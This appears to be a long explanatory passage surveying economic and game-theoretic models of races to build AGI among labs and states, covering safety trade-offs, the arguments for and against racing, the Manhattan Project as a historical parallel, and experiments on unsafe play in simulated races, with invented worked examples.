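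In the model, a firm can also expect to gain from achieving AGI only if the number of firms is below a critical level. Above that level, achieving AGI has a negative expected value, but firms still race. In an article by the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), where two of the three economists work, Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would affect a firm whether or not it raced, so it may as well race and hope to win.

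Some invented figures show how this can happen. Suppose a safe AGI is worth 10 to the firm that builds it, a catastrophe costs every firm 50, and the chance of catastrophe is 20 per cent. A firm without rivals would expect 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 50 = −2, and would not build. If a rival is going to build AGI anyway at the same risk, a firm that stays out expects −10. Joining and winning half the time gives it 4 − 10 = −6, so it joins. It would still join if its entry raised the chance of catastrophe to 27 per cent.

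Neither firm would want to build alone, and both would be better off if neither built. With these figures, they are in a stag hunt, so believable assurances from both sides could stop the race. Bueno de Mesquita suggests that firms may support regulation because common rules would relieve the pressure to sacrifice safety. That would help explain why some AI executives warn of catastrophe while investing billions in the technology. Another possible explanation is that these executives trust their own firms more than their rivals.

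Giving every firm more resources always makes AGI arrive sooner. When there are fewer firms than the critical number, it can also make AGI safer, because the firms spend some of the resources on safety, but above that number it raises the chance of catastrophe. Dziuda therefore favours limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain. In the model, a firm that convincingly commits to going slowly should also lead its rivals to slow down, and a cautious government project could have a similar effect.

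Polborn (2025) earlier reached a different conclusion about the number of competitors. In that model, players choose how recklessly to pursue a prize. The danger arises once there are two players, but adding more makes them less reckless. A recommendation to merge firms thus rests on a result that Polborn, one of its authors, had found reversed in the earlier model. That result also applies to a fixed pool of resources, whereas a new AI company usually brings its own money and chips.

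### The prize and the shared hazard

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models three AI companies, each with its own resources, during a "takeoff period". This period begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company decides what share of its computing power to use to make its models more capable. Another 5 per cent goes to safety research, and the rest is used to serve customers.

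The hazard rate is the monthly chance of a catastrophe, given that none has happened yet. In Gan's model, it rises with AI capability and the speed of progress, and falls as safety knowledge accumulates. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all three labs. If they survive, one of them wins a commercial prize worth half the industry's value. A one-year head start over a rival multiplies a lab's odds of beating that rival by 2.5.

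When the labs race, each spends half its computing power on capability research, the takeoff period lasts 18 months, and the chance of catastrophe is 75 per cent. The best common rule for the labs as a group would cut that research to 0.06 per cent of computing power, stretch the period to 69 months and reduce the chance of catastrophe to 6 per cent.

The difference arises because a lab that delays alone becomes less likely to win the prize. If one racing lab alone arrives a month later, the chance of survival rises by about 2.75 per cent of its current value. But the lab loses 0.25 per cent of its expected payoff by waiting and another 2.5 per cent because its odds of winning fall. The gain and loss are equal, so the lab has no reason to slow down. If all three labs arrive a month later, the chance of survival rises by about 8.3 per cent of its current value, from 25 per cent to roughly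 27. Their odds of winning don't change, so each loses only the 0.25 per cent from waiting.

Gan separates two causes of the race. Labs compete for the prize, and each lab disregards the danger its speed creates for the other two (the hazard externality).

| Situation | Computing power spent on capability research | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Labs race | 50% | 75% |
| Labs count the danger to others but still compete for the prize | 3.1% | 33% |
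| Labs disregard the danger to others but speed wins no prize | 0.33% | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 6% |

Removing the contest alone closes 91 per cent of the gap between 75 and 6 per cent, but if Gan removes the externality first, removing the contest afterwards closes only 39 per cent. Averaged over both orders, the contest accounts for 65 per cent of the gap. The order matters because the two causes multiply each other. A lab that counts only a third of the danger it creates will accept three times as much danger for any private gain, including a better chance at the prize.

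More labs make the race worse in this model too. Going from two labs to four shortens it from 28 months to under 15 and raises the chance of catastrophe from 53 to 81 per cent. These figures assume that the total danger at a given speed doesn't depend on the number of labs. If each lab instead adds its own danger, labs may slow down as their number grows, but Gan still finds that total risk rises with each added lab, up to five.

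In Gan's model, one lab's restraint reduces the chance of catastrophe only about a quarter as much as a common rule does. If a single lab cuts its capability research to 0.06 per cent, its rivals reduce theirs only from 50 to 35 per cent, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57 per cent. Gan agrees with Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues that rivals may slow down in response to a credible commitment, but finds that they don't slow down enough. A voluntary pledge by all three labs wouldn't hold, because each would gain by speeding up again.

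Open source works far better than either, at least in an ideal form where every lab publishes its capability findings immediately. No lab can then get ahead. Each lab's research also advances every other lab, so the trade-off between shared danger and arrival time is the same for one lab as for the whole industry. The labs therefore slow to the pace of the common rule. Gan acknowledges that real releases come late, that labs keep some research private, and that foreign rivals can read what they publish. An ordinary release of a finished model is far from this ideal.

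Gan also applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the voluntary agreement of September 2026 in which six companies accepted safety controls and audits. The accord doesn't limit speed, so Gan predicts that it will not slow the race. If the audits led every lab to devote 25 per cent of its computing power to safety, instead of 5, racing labs would use all the rest for capability research, and the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 54 per cent. Under a common rule with the same share devoted to safety, it would be 4 per cent.

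Risk compensation is milder here than in Stafford's model. If safety research became 25 per cent more productive and labs kept to their old speed, the chance of catastrophe would fall to 63 per cent. Because labs speed up, it falls only to 66 per cent. The extra speed cancels about a quarter of the improvement, which still leaves everyone safer. The prediction about the accord therefore concerns only speed. Audits could reduce risk considerably, but the model doesn't measure how well they find dangerous systems.

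### How much Gan's numbers depend on assumptions

The 18 months in Gan's comparison and the 75 per cent chance of catastrophe are assumptions taken from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumes that racing labs spend half their computing power on capability research, then sets the strength of the contest so that they choose to. The model therefore shows how strong the contest would have to be for the prize to make labs race at that speed, but it can't test whether they race that fast or whether the prize is what drives them.

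The 69-month figure, by contrast, is a result, but it depends on those inputs and others. The most important assumption is that safety knowledge keeps growing while labs wait, with half of its current growth requiring no computing power devoted to safety. If labs learned nothing while waiting, the wait would only prolong their exposure to danger, and even the common rule would not slow them down. A common rule that could delay AI by at most 12 months would lower the chance of catastrophe only to 47 per cent.

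If the chance of catastrophe were 25 per cent, the common rule would still reduce it to about 4 per cent. But the contest would then account for 44 per cent of the gap on average, and the externality would matter more. If the chance were below about 12 per cent, impatience and the externality alone would push labs past the assumed speed. The surveys of AI researchers that Gan cites have medians of 5 to 10 per cent, so someone who accepts those estimates can't use the model to blame the prize.

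The direction of the results depends less on the model's assumptions than their size does. Labs race faster than they would under a common rule at both levels of danger, and a takeoff period of 36 months gives similar results to one of 18. But if the prize were half as sensitive to arrival time, the racing labs would take 29 months and face a 49 per cent chance of catastrophe. Anything that makes it easier for customers to switch to a later, better model might therefore slow the race without any agreement between labs.

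### Who bears the harm, and where the advice conflicts

The competitors in these four models race even though they bear the catastrophe themselves, unlike an adopter that has reason to take risks because it bears only a tenth of the damage from its failures. Holding back gives a competitor little protection, because a rival's disaster would hurt it as much as its own. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a starker result in a model of when to deploy first. The loss from catastrophe appears in every player's payoff and cancels out of the decision, so making the catastrophe worse does nothing to deter the race.

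Stafford and colleagues also try a version in which a disaster harms mainly the state that caused it. The laggard is still tempted to gamble, and risk compensation still occurs, but the leader no longer wants to deploy early to prevent the laggard's disaster. A race can therefore occur without shared harm, though shared harm adds a motive for pre-emption.

The models do not establish what would be best for the public. Gan's common rule maximises the labs' own payoffs. It leaves out the harm to everyone else, which would favour a slower pace if counted, and the benefits to customers, which would favour a faster one.

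The models lead to contradictory conclusions about whether rivals should share technology. In Armstrong's model, when two teams have equal and publicly known capabilities, the winner takes no precautions. In Gan's model, labs that share everything slow to the safest pace of any regime. In the model by Stafford and colleagues, closing the capability gap helps when enmity is high and the laggard is capable, but hurts when the laggard would otherwise have waited.

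The models contradict each other because Armstrong's equal teams can get ahead by cutting safety, while Gan's labs can't get ahead at all, since every discovery reaches the others immediately. Partial sharing could therefore be worse than none if it brings rivals level and then leaves them to race privately for the next step. Armstrong and colleagues do recommend sharing technology, but as a way to reduce enmity, and that benefit would have to outweigh the effect of a smaller gap between teams.

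Armstrong and colleagues' advice about secrecy is also hard to combine with a shared limit on capability research. Hiding capabilities makes the teams in their model safer, but labs that agreed to a limit would have to check that nobody was cheating, since a secret advance would improve the cheater's odds of winning. Armstrong and colleagues note that secrecy can make agreement harder. Inspectors could perhaps avoid part of this problem by verifying how labs use their computing power without revealing what their models can do.

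The disagreement about safety research is smaller than it looks. The labs in Gan's model are already racing, and Stafford and colleagues also find that making technology safer reduces the danger when competitors already deploy their strongest technology at every stage. Their warning applies to competitors who are still holding back. A government deciding whether to publish a partial fix would therefore need to know whether its rival is holding back because of the danger that the fix would reduce.

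## Whether a rival's system must be matched

A country that fears a rival's AI can present building its own as self-defence. It can argue that the rival will deploy a system whatever others do. If that system works, the country may never catch up, and if it fails catastrophically, the country will suffer as much as the rival. Holding back would therefore give up the advantage without avoiding the danger. Whether this argument holds depends on how the country's own system would change the total danger and how certain the rival is to deploy.

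### Conditions for matching

An invented example makes the conditions exact. A defender must decide whether to deploy an AI system because a rival is about to deploy one. The rival's system causes a shared catastrophe with probability p, and the defender's with probability q. The defender values the outcomes as follows:

| Outcome | Value to the defender |
|---|---|
| Only the defender deploys, and its system works | W |
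| Both deploy, and both systems work (parity) | S |
| Nobody deploys | 0 |
| Only the rival deploys, and its system works | −L |
| Any system causes a shared catastrophe | −D |

Suppose there is room for only one system, so that whoever deploys first keeps the other from deploying. If the defender goes first, it expects (1 − q)W − qD. If it waits, the rival deploys, and the defender expects −(1 − p)L − pD. Going first is better when

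(1 − q)W + (1 − p)L > (q − p)D.

The left side is what the defender gains by winning instead of losing. The right side is the expected harm added by deploying its own system instead of the rival's. If the two systems are equally dangerous, q − p is zero and D has no effect. The defender should then deploy even if a failure would kill everyone, because the rival would otherwise create the same risk.

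If the defender's system is more dangerous than the rival's, D matters a great deal. Suppose W and L are both 10 and the rival's system fails 10 per cent of the time. The defender should then go first if its own system fails less than 26 per cent of the time when D is 100, less than 11.8 per cent when D is 1,000, and less than 10.2 per cent when D is 10,000.

Now suppose the two systems run side by side, as two countries' autonomous weapons would. The defender's system no longer removes the danger from the rival's. If the rival's system fails, the catastrophe happens whether or not the defender has matched it, so the defender's choice matters only if the rival's system works. In that case, a defender that held back gets −L. If the two systems fail independently, a defender that matched expects (1 − q)S − qD. Matching is better when

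q < (S + L)/(S + D).

If S is 0 and L is 10, the defender should match only if its system fails less than 10 per cent of the time when D is 100, and less than 1 per cent of the time when D is 1,000. A worse catastrophe is now a strong reason to hold back. It also makes the condition harder to check, because the number of failure-free trials the defender needs rises in proportion to D.

If the two systems always fail together, D again makes no difference, because the defender's system works whenever the rival's does and matching adds no danger. Real systems probably fail together only some of the time, since tests suggest that rival models share some weaknesses but not others. The danger of matching depends on the chance that the defender's system fails when the rival's works. If each fails 4 per cent of the time and half of those failures coincide, that chance is about 2 per cent, which is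 low enough to justify matching when D is 100 but not when D is 1,000.

### The suicide region

In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, the finance scholar David Tan studies the case with room for only one system. Two players compete to deploy AGI, and deploying it costs a fixed sum. If the AGI does what its developers intend, the first to deploy takes most or all of its value. Otherwise, both players suffer the full catastrophe. The chance of success rises with the time spent on safety research, quickly at first and then more slowly.

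How much AGI must be worth before a player deploys it depends on what the player compares deployment with. Suppose deploying costs 10, AGI has an 80 per cent chance of working as intended, and the loser gets nothing. Tan's formulas then give these thresholds:

| Cost of a catastrophe to each player | Value above which deploying first beats letting the rival deploy | Value above which the player expects to gain from deploying | Value above which the two players together expect to gain |
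|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 12.5 | 37.5 | 62.5 |
| 1,000 | 12.5 | 262.5 | 512.5 |

If AGI is worth 30 and a catastrophe means a loss of 100, a player expects to lose by deploying, but to lose more if the rival deploys first. Tan calls the range of AGI values where this holds, from 12.5 to 37.5, the "suicide region". A worse catastrophe widens the region because the upper limit rises while the lower limit stays the same.

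In the model, a player who considers catastrophe a thousand times worse than defeat would still deploy if it believed its rival was about to deploy something equally dangerous. The suicide region therefore doesn't depend on states regarding certain defeat as worse than a high risk of catastrophe, which is how an article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, explains it.

A developer that believes its own system is safer than its rival's has a further reason to hurry, which Tan calls the saviour premium. It equals D multiplied by the difference between the two failure rates. If D is 1,000 and a developer thinks its system will fail 8 per cent of the time and the rival's 10 per cent, the premium is 20, twice the value of winning in the earlier example. The people most afraid of catastrophe can therefore have the strongest motive to race. But two rivals can each believe their own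 system is safer, and at least one of them must be wrong. Telling a failure rate of 8 per cent from one of 10 would take roughly 3,000 trials of each system, which developers cannot run when each failure would be a catastrophe.

Tan's remedies are meant to change what players gain and lose. In the example where a catastrophe causes a loss of 100, if the loser received 40 per cent of AGI's value, neither player would deploy until deployment was worthwhile for the two combined. With a loss of 1,000, the share would have to be 49 per cent. Regulators could also require a deposit that a developer forfeits by deploying without a safety certificate. To correct the incentives fully, the deposit would have to be twice each player's loss from the catastrophe. Tan admits that nobody could pay this when the catastrophe is global, but a smaller deposit would still help.

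Tan also predicts that a limited AI disaster would not stop the race, because it would only raise people's estimate of how bad a catastrophe could be. But a disaster might also convince developers that their systems are less likely to work. If their estimate of the chance of success fell from 80 to 40 per cent, the value at which going first becomes worthwhile would double from 12.5 to 25.

### Danger that slows a race

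Fudenberg and Koh come close to the opposite conclusion. In their model, two firms choose at every moment how fast to advance their capability, from zero to a maximum speed. Safety knowledge advances by itself at a fixed fraction of that maximum. There is no danger while the more advanced firm stays within what safety knowledge can handle. Once it goes further, the firms face a disaster that would end both their profits, with a hazard rate that never falls as the gap between capability and safety knowledge widens. A firm's profit rises with its own capability and falls by a smaller amount with its rival's.

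This example uses invented figures. At full speed, a firm's own progress raises its profit at a rate of 20 per cent a year, and its rival's progress lowers that profit at a rate of 10 per cent a year. Safety advances at half that speed, and the hazard rate is constant beyond the safety line.

If both firms race, their profits grow at 10 per cent a year, and if both keep to the safety line, at 5 per cent. When the hazard rate is below 5 per cent a year, the extra five percentage points of growth outweigh the hazard, so both firms prefer to race and no agreement to pace will last. A firm slightly ahead of a rival that always races can slow to the safety line, which gives up ten points of growth but avoids the hazard until the rival catches up. If the hazard rate is above 10 per cent a year, slowing down is worthwhile, so pacing can be an equilibrium but universal racing can't. Between 5 and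 10 per cent, both are equilibria, and the outcome depends on what each firm expects of the other.

Fudenberg and Koh give an example from this middle range. A leader on the safety line slows down until its rival catches up. If the rival then slows down too, both stay safe permanently. If the rival keeps racing, the leader has given up its lead for a short period of safety, and ends up about 1.5 per cent worse off than if it had raced from the start.

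Even when the hazard rate is high, a leader already far beyond the safety line keeps racing, because safety would take too long to catch up and the leader's existing systems would stay dangerous in the meantime. In the pacing equilibrium, the weaker firm races until it matches its rival's capability, and then both slow to the speed at which safety improves.

Secrecy makes pacing harder. If a firm advances twice as fast as safety and can hide its progress for six months, it gains the equivalent of three months' work at full speed before its rival can respond. In the middle range, pacing lasts only if this delay is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside AI companies could shorten it.

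### Why the two models disagree

| Assumption | Tan | Fudenberg and Koh |
|---|---|---|
| Choice | Whether to deploy first, once and for all | How fast to advance, at every moment |
| Effect of holding back | The rival deploys an equally dangerous system | If the leader holds back, the danger falls until the rival catches up |
| Position of the player behind | Gets little or nothing | Keeps earning, and can catch up |

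The rival's certain deployment matters most. Return to the case with room for only one system, and suppose that if the defender waits, the rival deploys with probability r. If both systems are equally dangerous, going first is now better only when (1 − p)(W + rL) > (1 − r)pD. The cost of catastrophe counts again as soon as r is below 1, because by waiting the defender might avoid the gamble altogether. With W and L at 10 and both systems failing 10 per cent of the time, the defender needs this much confidence that the rival would deploy:

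| Cost of a catastrophe (D) | Confidence needed before going first |
|---|---|
| 100 | 5% |
| 1,000 | 83% |
| 10,000 | 98% |

Tan agrees that if monitoring showed a rival was years from deploying AGI, the leader could stop worrying about being overtaken and weigh the danger in the ordinary way. But Tan expects this to change as deployment approaches, because a laggard that learned it was about to lose might release an unsafe system in desperation. The disagreement between the models is therefore largely about facts. Tan's result applies to the end of a race between two capable players who are both determined to finish it, while Fudenberg and Koh's applies to the years before, when each player can still see and respond to what the other does.

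### When one side's restraint depends on the other's

A defender also has to consider what it would do if the rival held back. Building alone is then worthwhile when (1 − q)W exceeds qD, which means when q is below W/(W + D). With W and L at 10, S at 0 and D at 100, that limit is 9.1 per cent, slightly below the 10 per cent limit for matching. If the two sides' systems are equally dangerous and run side by side, the defender's best choice is:

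| Chance that each system fails | If failures are independent | If the systems fail together or not at all |
|---|---|---|
| Below 9.1% | Build, whatever the rival does | Build, whatever the rival does |
| 9.1% to 10% | Build only if the rival builds | Build only if the rival builds |
| Above 10% | Hold back, whatever the rival does | Build only if the rival builds |

Below 9.1 per cent, the two sides are in a prisoner's dilemma, because each does best to build whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if neither had built. If each side does best to build only when its rival builds, they are in a coordination game, and reassurance can prevent a race. Shared weaknesses widen the range in which reassurance can work, because they remove the defender's reason to stay out once the rival has built.

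Abraham and colleagues assume that exactly one of two countries will develop AGI, so neither country decides whether it arrives. Each chooses only between a baseline pace and a faster one that neglects risk. The countries choose simultaneously, before either has committed, whereas Tan's players treat the rival's acceleration as given. Abraham and colleagues' game also becomes a coordination game when the shared harm is large enough. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, also reports that adding cumulative shared risks to such a game could create conditions for cooperation.

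### The case for racing to AGI

The best-known argument for racing comes from *Situational Awareness* (2024), a series of essays by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. Aschenbrenner expected superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, to bring decisive economic and military power, and wrote that "the free world's very survival will be at stake". He thought a treaty was unlikely to hold, because a country that broke it and got a few months ahead might stay ahead for good. He also argued that racing could improve safety, because a country with a comfortable lead could use some of it to make its systems safe, which would not be possible in a close race.

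Dario Amodei proposed a similar strategy that year, in which a coalition of democracies would build powerful AI quickly, restrict rivals' access to chips, and win other countries over with its military superiority and an offer to share the benefits. By September 2026, Amodei was calling for pacing, but others still spoke of a race. The US government's 2025 AI plan called winning it "imperative". *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes President Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" It also quotes an August 2026 statement in which Mark Zuckerberg, head of Meta, favoured measures that speed up American innovation and slow down rivals.

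Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who oppose racing, identify four assumptions behind it:

- AGI is feasible soon.
- Whoever controls it while others do not can dominate them.
- A country's security depends on who that is.
- Some other country is racing or soon will be.

They also set out the best supporting arguments. If AGI would cure diseases and make people richer, delaying it would lead to more deaths. Safety researchers may need advanced systems both to study and to help with the research. And if AI speeds up AI research, a small lead could quickly become a large one.

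The argument about using a lead for safety applies even to a country that cares only about avoiding catastrophe. Fudenberg and Koh in effect test it when the leader in their model slows to the safety line. In their middle range, this is worthwhile only if the rival also slows down once it has caught up. Rendall and colleagues add that, for the plan to work, China would have to let the United States reach superintelligence without attacking first, and an American government that had won the race would have to care enough about safety to use its lead for it.

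### The case against

Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the assumptions behind racing to build superintelligence imply that the race endangers the country running it. If superintelligence could neutralise a nuclear arsenal, a nuclear-armed adversary would have a reason to attack the data centres used to develop it before the work was finished. Losing control of a system able to defeat every army would be fatal to the country that built it. The few people in command of the system would also have overwhelming power over their own country, which undermines the claim that an American victory would protect democracy.

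If spies can steal the system, the rival keeps up and racing achieves nothing, but if they can't, the rival's remaining option is force. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways to race without a serious risk of war. The rival might not understand what is at stake, but then it isn't racing. The project might stay secret, though its size makes that unlikely. Or the rival might expect to win, but then the race would be so close that nobody would have time for safety.

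They conclude that the two sides face a trust dilemma, also called a stag hunt. In their illustrative payoffs, each side gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these numbers, a country should hold back if it sees more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too. The conclusion depends on these payoffs, however, and if winning alone is worth more than mutual restraint, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma.

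Katzke and Futerman also describe a case that favours building. In it, the United States thinks it has a 10 per cent chance of losing control of its superintelligence, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if the United States does not. It considers Chinese dominance as bad as human extinction, so it builds. That decision depends heavily on how bad it considers dominance compared with extinction. If China would also have a 10 per cent chance of losing control of its system, the United States should hold back if it considers extinction more than 2.25 times as bad as Chinese dominance. This calculation leaves out what the United States would gain from success.

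Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum revise the prisoner's dilemma they use to represent the case for racing. They lower the payoff for mutual racing from 2 to 1, because a race leaves less time for safety research and for laws and institutions to adapt, and makes nuclear war more likely. They lower the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3, the same as for mutual restraint, because a small lead may not bring dominance and a rival could catch up through theft or sabotage. If they are right that a small lead doesn't bring dominance, losing also does less harm, which weakens the case for matching a rival's system.

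They say that racing is then no longer the dominant strategy, but in their revised table it is still never worse than holding back. If the rival holds back, both choices give 3, and if the rival races, racing gives 1 and holding back gives 0. Their conclusion therefore depends on a further claim, that a country's choice influences its rival's. Suppose the rival would hold back 20 per cent of the time if the country races. Holding back is then better if it raises the chance that the rival holds back above 47 per cent. The claim is plausible where each side watches the other closely, but it has the least evidence of any part of their case.

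Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what a country should do if its rival is certain to race. They consider such certainty unrealistic, and note that extinction might be much worse than a rival's dominance. In that case, the matching conditions imply that the country should match if its system would replace one at least as dangerous, or would fail only when the rival's does. It should hold back if its system would add a second, independent risk of catastrophe and is too likely to fail.

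The physicist Max Tegmark goes further in *The Hopium Wars* (2024), calling the contest a "suicide race" in which both sides lose if either one finishes. He argues that researchers are closer to building AGI than to knowing how to control it. If so, p and q are both close to 1, and there is almost no chance that a rival's success will hurt anyone. This gives both governments a strong reason to stop, but it offers little guidance to a government that is certain its rival will finish, because its own choice would hardly affect the outcome.

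Tegmark proposes developing AI tools that people can control and banning AGI until its makers can show how unlikely it is to fail, as makers of jet engines must. Each country would do this in its own interest, as it does when it regulates drugs and aircraft. A country that thinks AGI is more likely to ruin it than to make it dominant has reason to ban its own companies from building AGI even without a treaty. But Amodei and Aschenbrenner accept that loss of control is possible and expect to avoid it, so Tegmark's argument is convincing only to people who share his pessimism about control.

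A country can also limit the harm a rival's system could do to it. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) advises the United States to put avoiding disaster first, rather than trying to win the race or slow it. Part of its advice is to develop ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled forces. In the side-by-side example, when D is 100, a defence that cut the loss from a rival's success from 10 to 5 would lower the highest failure rate at which matching makes sense from 10 to 5 per cent. The country would then have less reason to deploy a fragile system of its own.

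### Whether the rival is building it

The case for matching a rival's system also assumes that the rival is going ahead. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubted in 2025 that a race to AGI was under way, because governments were investing little in the most advanced systems, researchers moved freely between countries, and developers were publishing many leading models. In October 2026, Rendall and colleagues still found no sign in China's public statements or conduct that it was trying to beat the United States to superintelligence. They cite research by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who attributes claims of such a race almost entirely to people and organisations linked to the United States, including technology companies with an interest in lighter regulation.

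A country could be running a secret programme whatever its public conduct, and it can build dangerous systems without aiming at superintelligence. But the burden of proof is heavy when the catastrophe would be shared, as the 83 and 98 per cent figures illustrate.

The American atomic bomb shows how such a premise can be wrong. Chemists in Berlin discovered nuclear fission in December 1938. In August 1939, Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt that a bomb might be possible and that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovak mines it had seized. The fear was reasonable, because Germany had some of the world's best physicists and its army took up uranium research that year.

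In 1942 the German army concluded that an atomic bomb would come too late to affect the war, and gave up control of most of the research. The same year, the United States started the Manhattan Project, which came to employ more than 100,000 people, without knowing that Germany had largely abandoned the effort.

In November 1944, the Alsos mission, an American team that followed the Allied armies in search of German nuclear research, seized the papers of the physicist Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker in Strasbourg. Samuel Goudsmit, the mission's scientific head, concluded from them that Germany had no atomic bomb and would not have one soon. In his memoir *Alsos* (1947), Goudsmit recalls telling an army officer that the United States would now not need to use its own bomb. The officer replied that if the country had such a weapon, it would use it.

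Joseph Rotblat, a Polish-born physicist, had joined the project because he feared a German bomb. Late in 1944 he heard that the Germans had given up on building one, and he asked to leave. He left on Christmas Eve. In *Leaving the Bomb Project* (1985), Rotblat writes that colleagues who stayed were curious to see whether the bomb would work, hoped it would save lives by ending the war with Japan, or feared for their careers. He also recalls General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, saying at a dinner in March 1944 that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviet Union, though this rests on Rotblat's memory four decades later. The project continued after Germany surrendered in May 1945, and the Americans exploded the first bomb in the Trinity test on 16 July.

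The project also helped create a rival. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that Western journals had stopped publishing work on fission, guessed the reason, and wrote to Stalin urging a Soviet programme. Spies later supplied details of the American design, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949. This supports Katzke and Futerman's doubts about keeping a large project secret.

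The United States may still have been right to start its bomb programme. Its leaders didn't expect a working American bomb to destroy their own country, so even a modest chance of a German bomb could justify the effort. Justifying a catastrophically fragile AI system would take far better evidence about the rival than the Americans had in 1942. The case also suggests that such evidence, if it comes late, may not stop a programme that has acquired other purposes.

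The physicists did consider a shared catastrophe. In 1942 Edward Teller raised the possibility that the heat of a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Arthur Compton, a leader of the project, said years later that it would have been "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity, as quoted by Katzke and Futerman. Hans Bethe's calculations soon indicated that the reaction could not sustain itself, so the work continued, and the scientists at Trinity believed they had ruled out the danger. They could do this because known physics let them calculate how fast the burning air would lose heat. Nobody can yet make a comparable calculation for a large neural network.

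Compton's position is also hard to reconcile with the self-defence argument. If an American bomb could have ignited the atmosphere, a German one could have too, so the two systems would fail together or not at all. If Germany had been certain to explode a bomb, American restraint would have saved nobody unless a warning had persuaded the Germans to stop. Restraint made sense only if Germany might never build a bomb, and by the summer of 1942 Germany had almost stopped trying to build one.

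## Experiments and simulation games about AI races

Formal models of AI races assume that competitors work out which choice serves them best. People may instead copy each other, misjudge the odds or race because they hate to lose. Researchers have therefore run simulated races with volunteers, officials and AI models to see what they choose.

### The game behind the experiments

The two main experiments use versions of a game that Han, Pereira and colleagues set out in *To regulate or not* (2019). Two developers race towards a prize over many rounds, and in each round they simultaneously choose to develop safely or unsafely. Developing safely costs money and moves a developer forward at a speed of 1, while developing unsafely is free and faster. In every round the developers split a small income in proportion to their speeds. The first to finish wins the prize, and if they tie, they split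 it equally. A developer that always develops unsafely has a probability p of a setback that destroys all its earnings, and one that does so half the time has half that probability.

Suppose the prize is much larger than the income and unsafe development is 1.5 times as fast. If both developers always play safe, each gets half the prize. If both always play unsafe, they split the prize sooner but lose it with probability p, so each earns on average 1.5(1 − p) times as much per round. Both are better off playing safe when p is above 33 per cent.

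A developer choosing alone may see it differently. Suppose it thinks its opponent is equally likely to play safe or unsafe. If it plays safe, it expects a quarter of the prize, because it gets half against a safe opponent and nothing against an unsafe one. If it plays unsafe, it expects three quarters and gets it 1.5 times as fast. Playing unsafe therefore earns 4.5 times as much per round before allowing for setbacks, so playing safe is better only when p, the chance of a setback, is above 78 per cent.

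Han and colleagues simulated a population of developers that tend to copy whichever strategy earns most. When p, the risk of a setback from unsafe play, was between 33 and 78 per cent, unsafe play took over although everyone would have earned more by playing safe. They conclude that regulation would help in this range but do harm below 33 per cent, where speed is worth the risk. They count only the developers' earnings. If a setback also hurt the public, safe play would be better for society at lower risks too.

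The boundaries stay the same if a setback hurts all the racers, and adding racers widens the range in which regulation helps. But when the finish is so distant that income matters more than the prize, safe play usually spreads by itself, provided that setbacks are likely enough or inspectors catch enough unsafe developers. Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues find in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) that unsafe play is also less common when a few developers have far more rivals than the rest.

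### People racing for a prize

All of these developers were computer programs. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, gave the game to people. They recruited 471 volunteers online, of whom 340 completed the experiment, and asked each to run a company racing against another participant's. A safe move took the company forward 1 step and an unsafe move 1.5 steps. From the fifth round on, the race had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each round, so it lasted nine rounds on average and nobody knew which would be the last. The company with the most steps won 100 units, worth £2, or 50 if the two tied. Each round also paid a player as follows:

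| Player's move | Opponent plays safe | Opponent plays unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

A player who won or tied could then suffer a setback that wiped out everything they had earned in the race. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had acted unsafely, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group.

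Here is an invented race with a maximum risk of 60 per cent:

| Round | A's move | B's move | Steps so far (A, B) | Earned in the round (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unsafe | Safe | 1.5, 1 | 2.4, 0.6 |
| 2 | Unsafe | Unsafe | 3, 2.5 | 2, 2 |
| 3 | Safe | Unsafe | 4, 4 | 0.6, 2.4 |
| 4 | Safe | Safe | 5, 5 | 1, 1 |
| 5 | Unsafe | Safe | 6.5, 6 | 2.4, 0.6 |

If the race ends here, A wins by half a step and has 108.4 units. A was unsafe in three of the five rounds, so its chance of a setback is three fifths of 60 per cent, or 36 per cent. Its expected earnings are therefore 0.64 × 108.4 = 69.4 units. B keeps 6.6 units for certain.

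If A had played safe in the last round, the two would have tied, and A's expected payoff would have been only 43.3. If B had matched A's last unsafe move, they would also have tied, and B's expected payoff would have been 37.1. Each unsafe move would have raised the expected payoff of the player making it, even at a maximum risk of 90 per cent. The prize is so large compared with the income that moving ahead at the end adds far more to a player's expected payoff than the extra risk takes away.

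Over a whole race of average length, players who stick to one kind of move can expect these earnings:

| Maximum risk | Both always safe | Both always unsafe | One always unsafe, the other always safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 each | 61.2 each | 109.4 and 5.4 |
| 60% | 59 each | 27.2 each | 48.6 and 5.4 |
| 90% | 59 each | 6.8 each | 12.2 and 5.4 |

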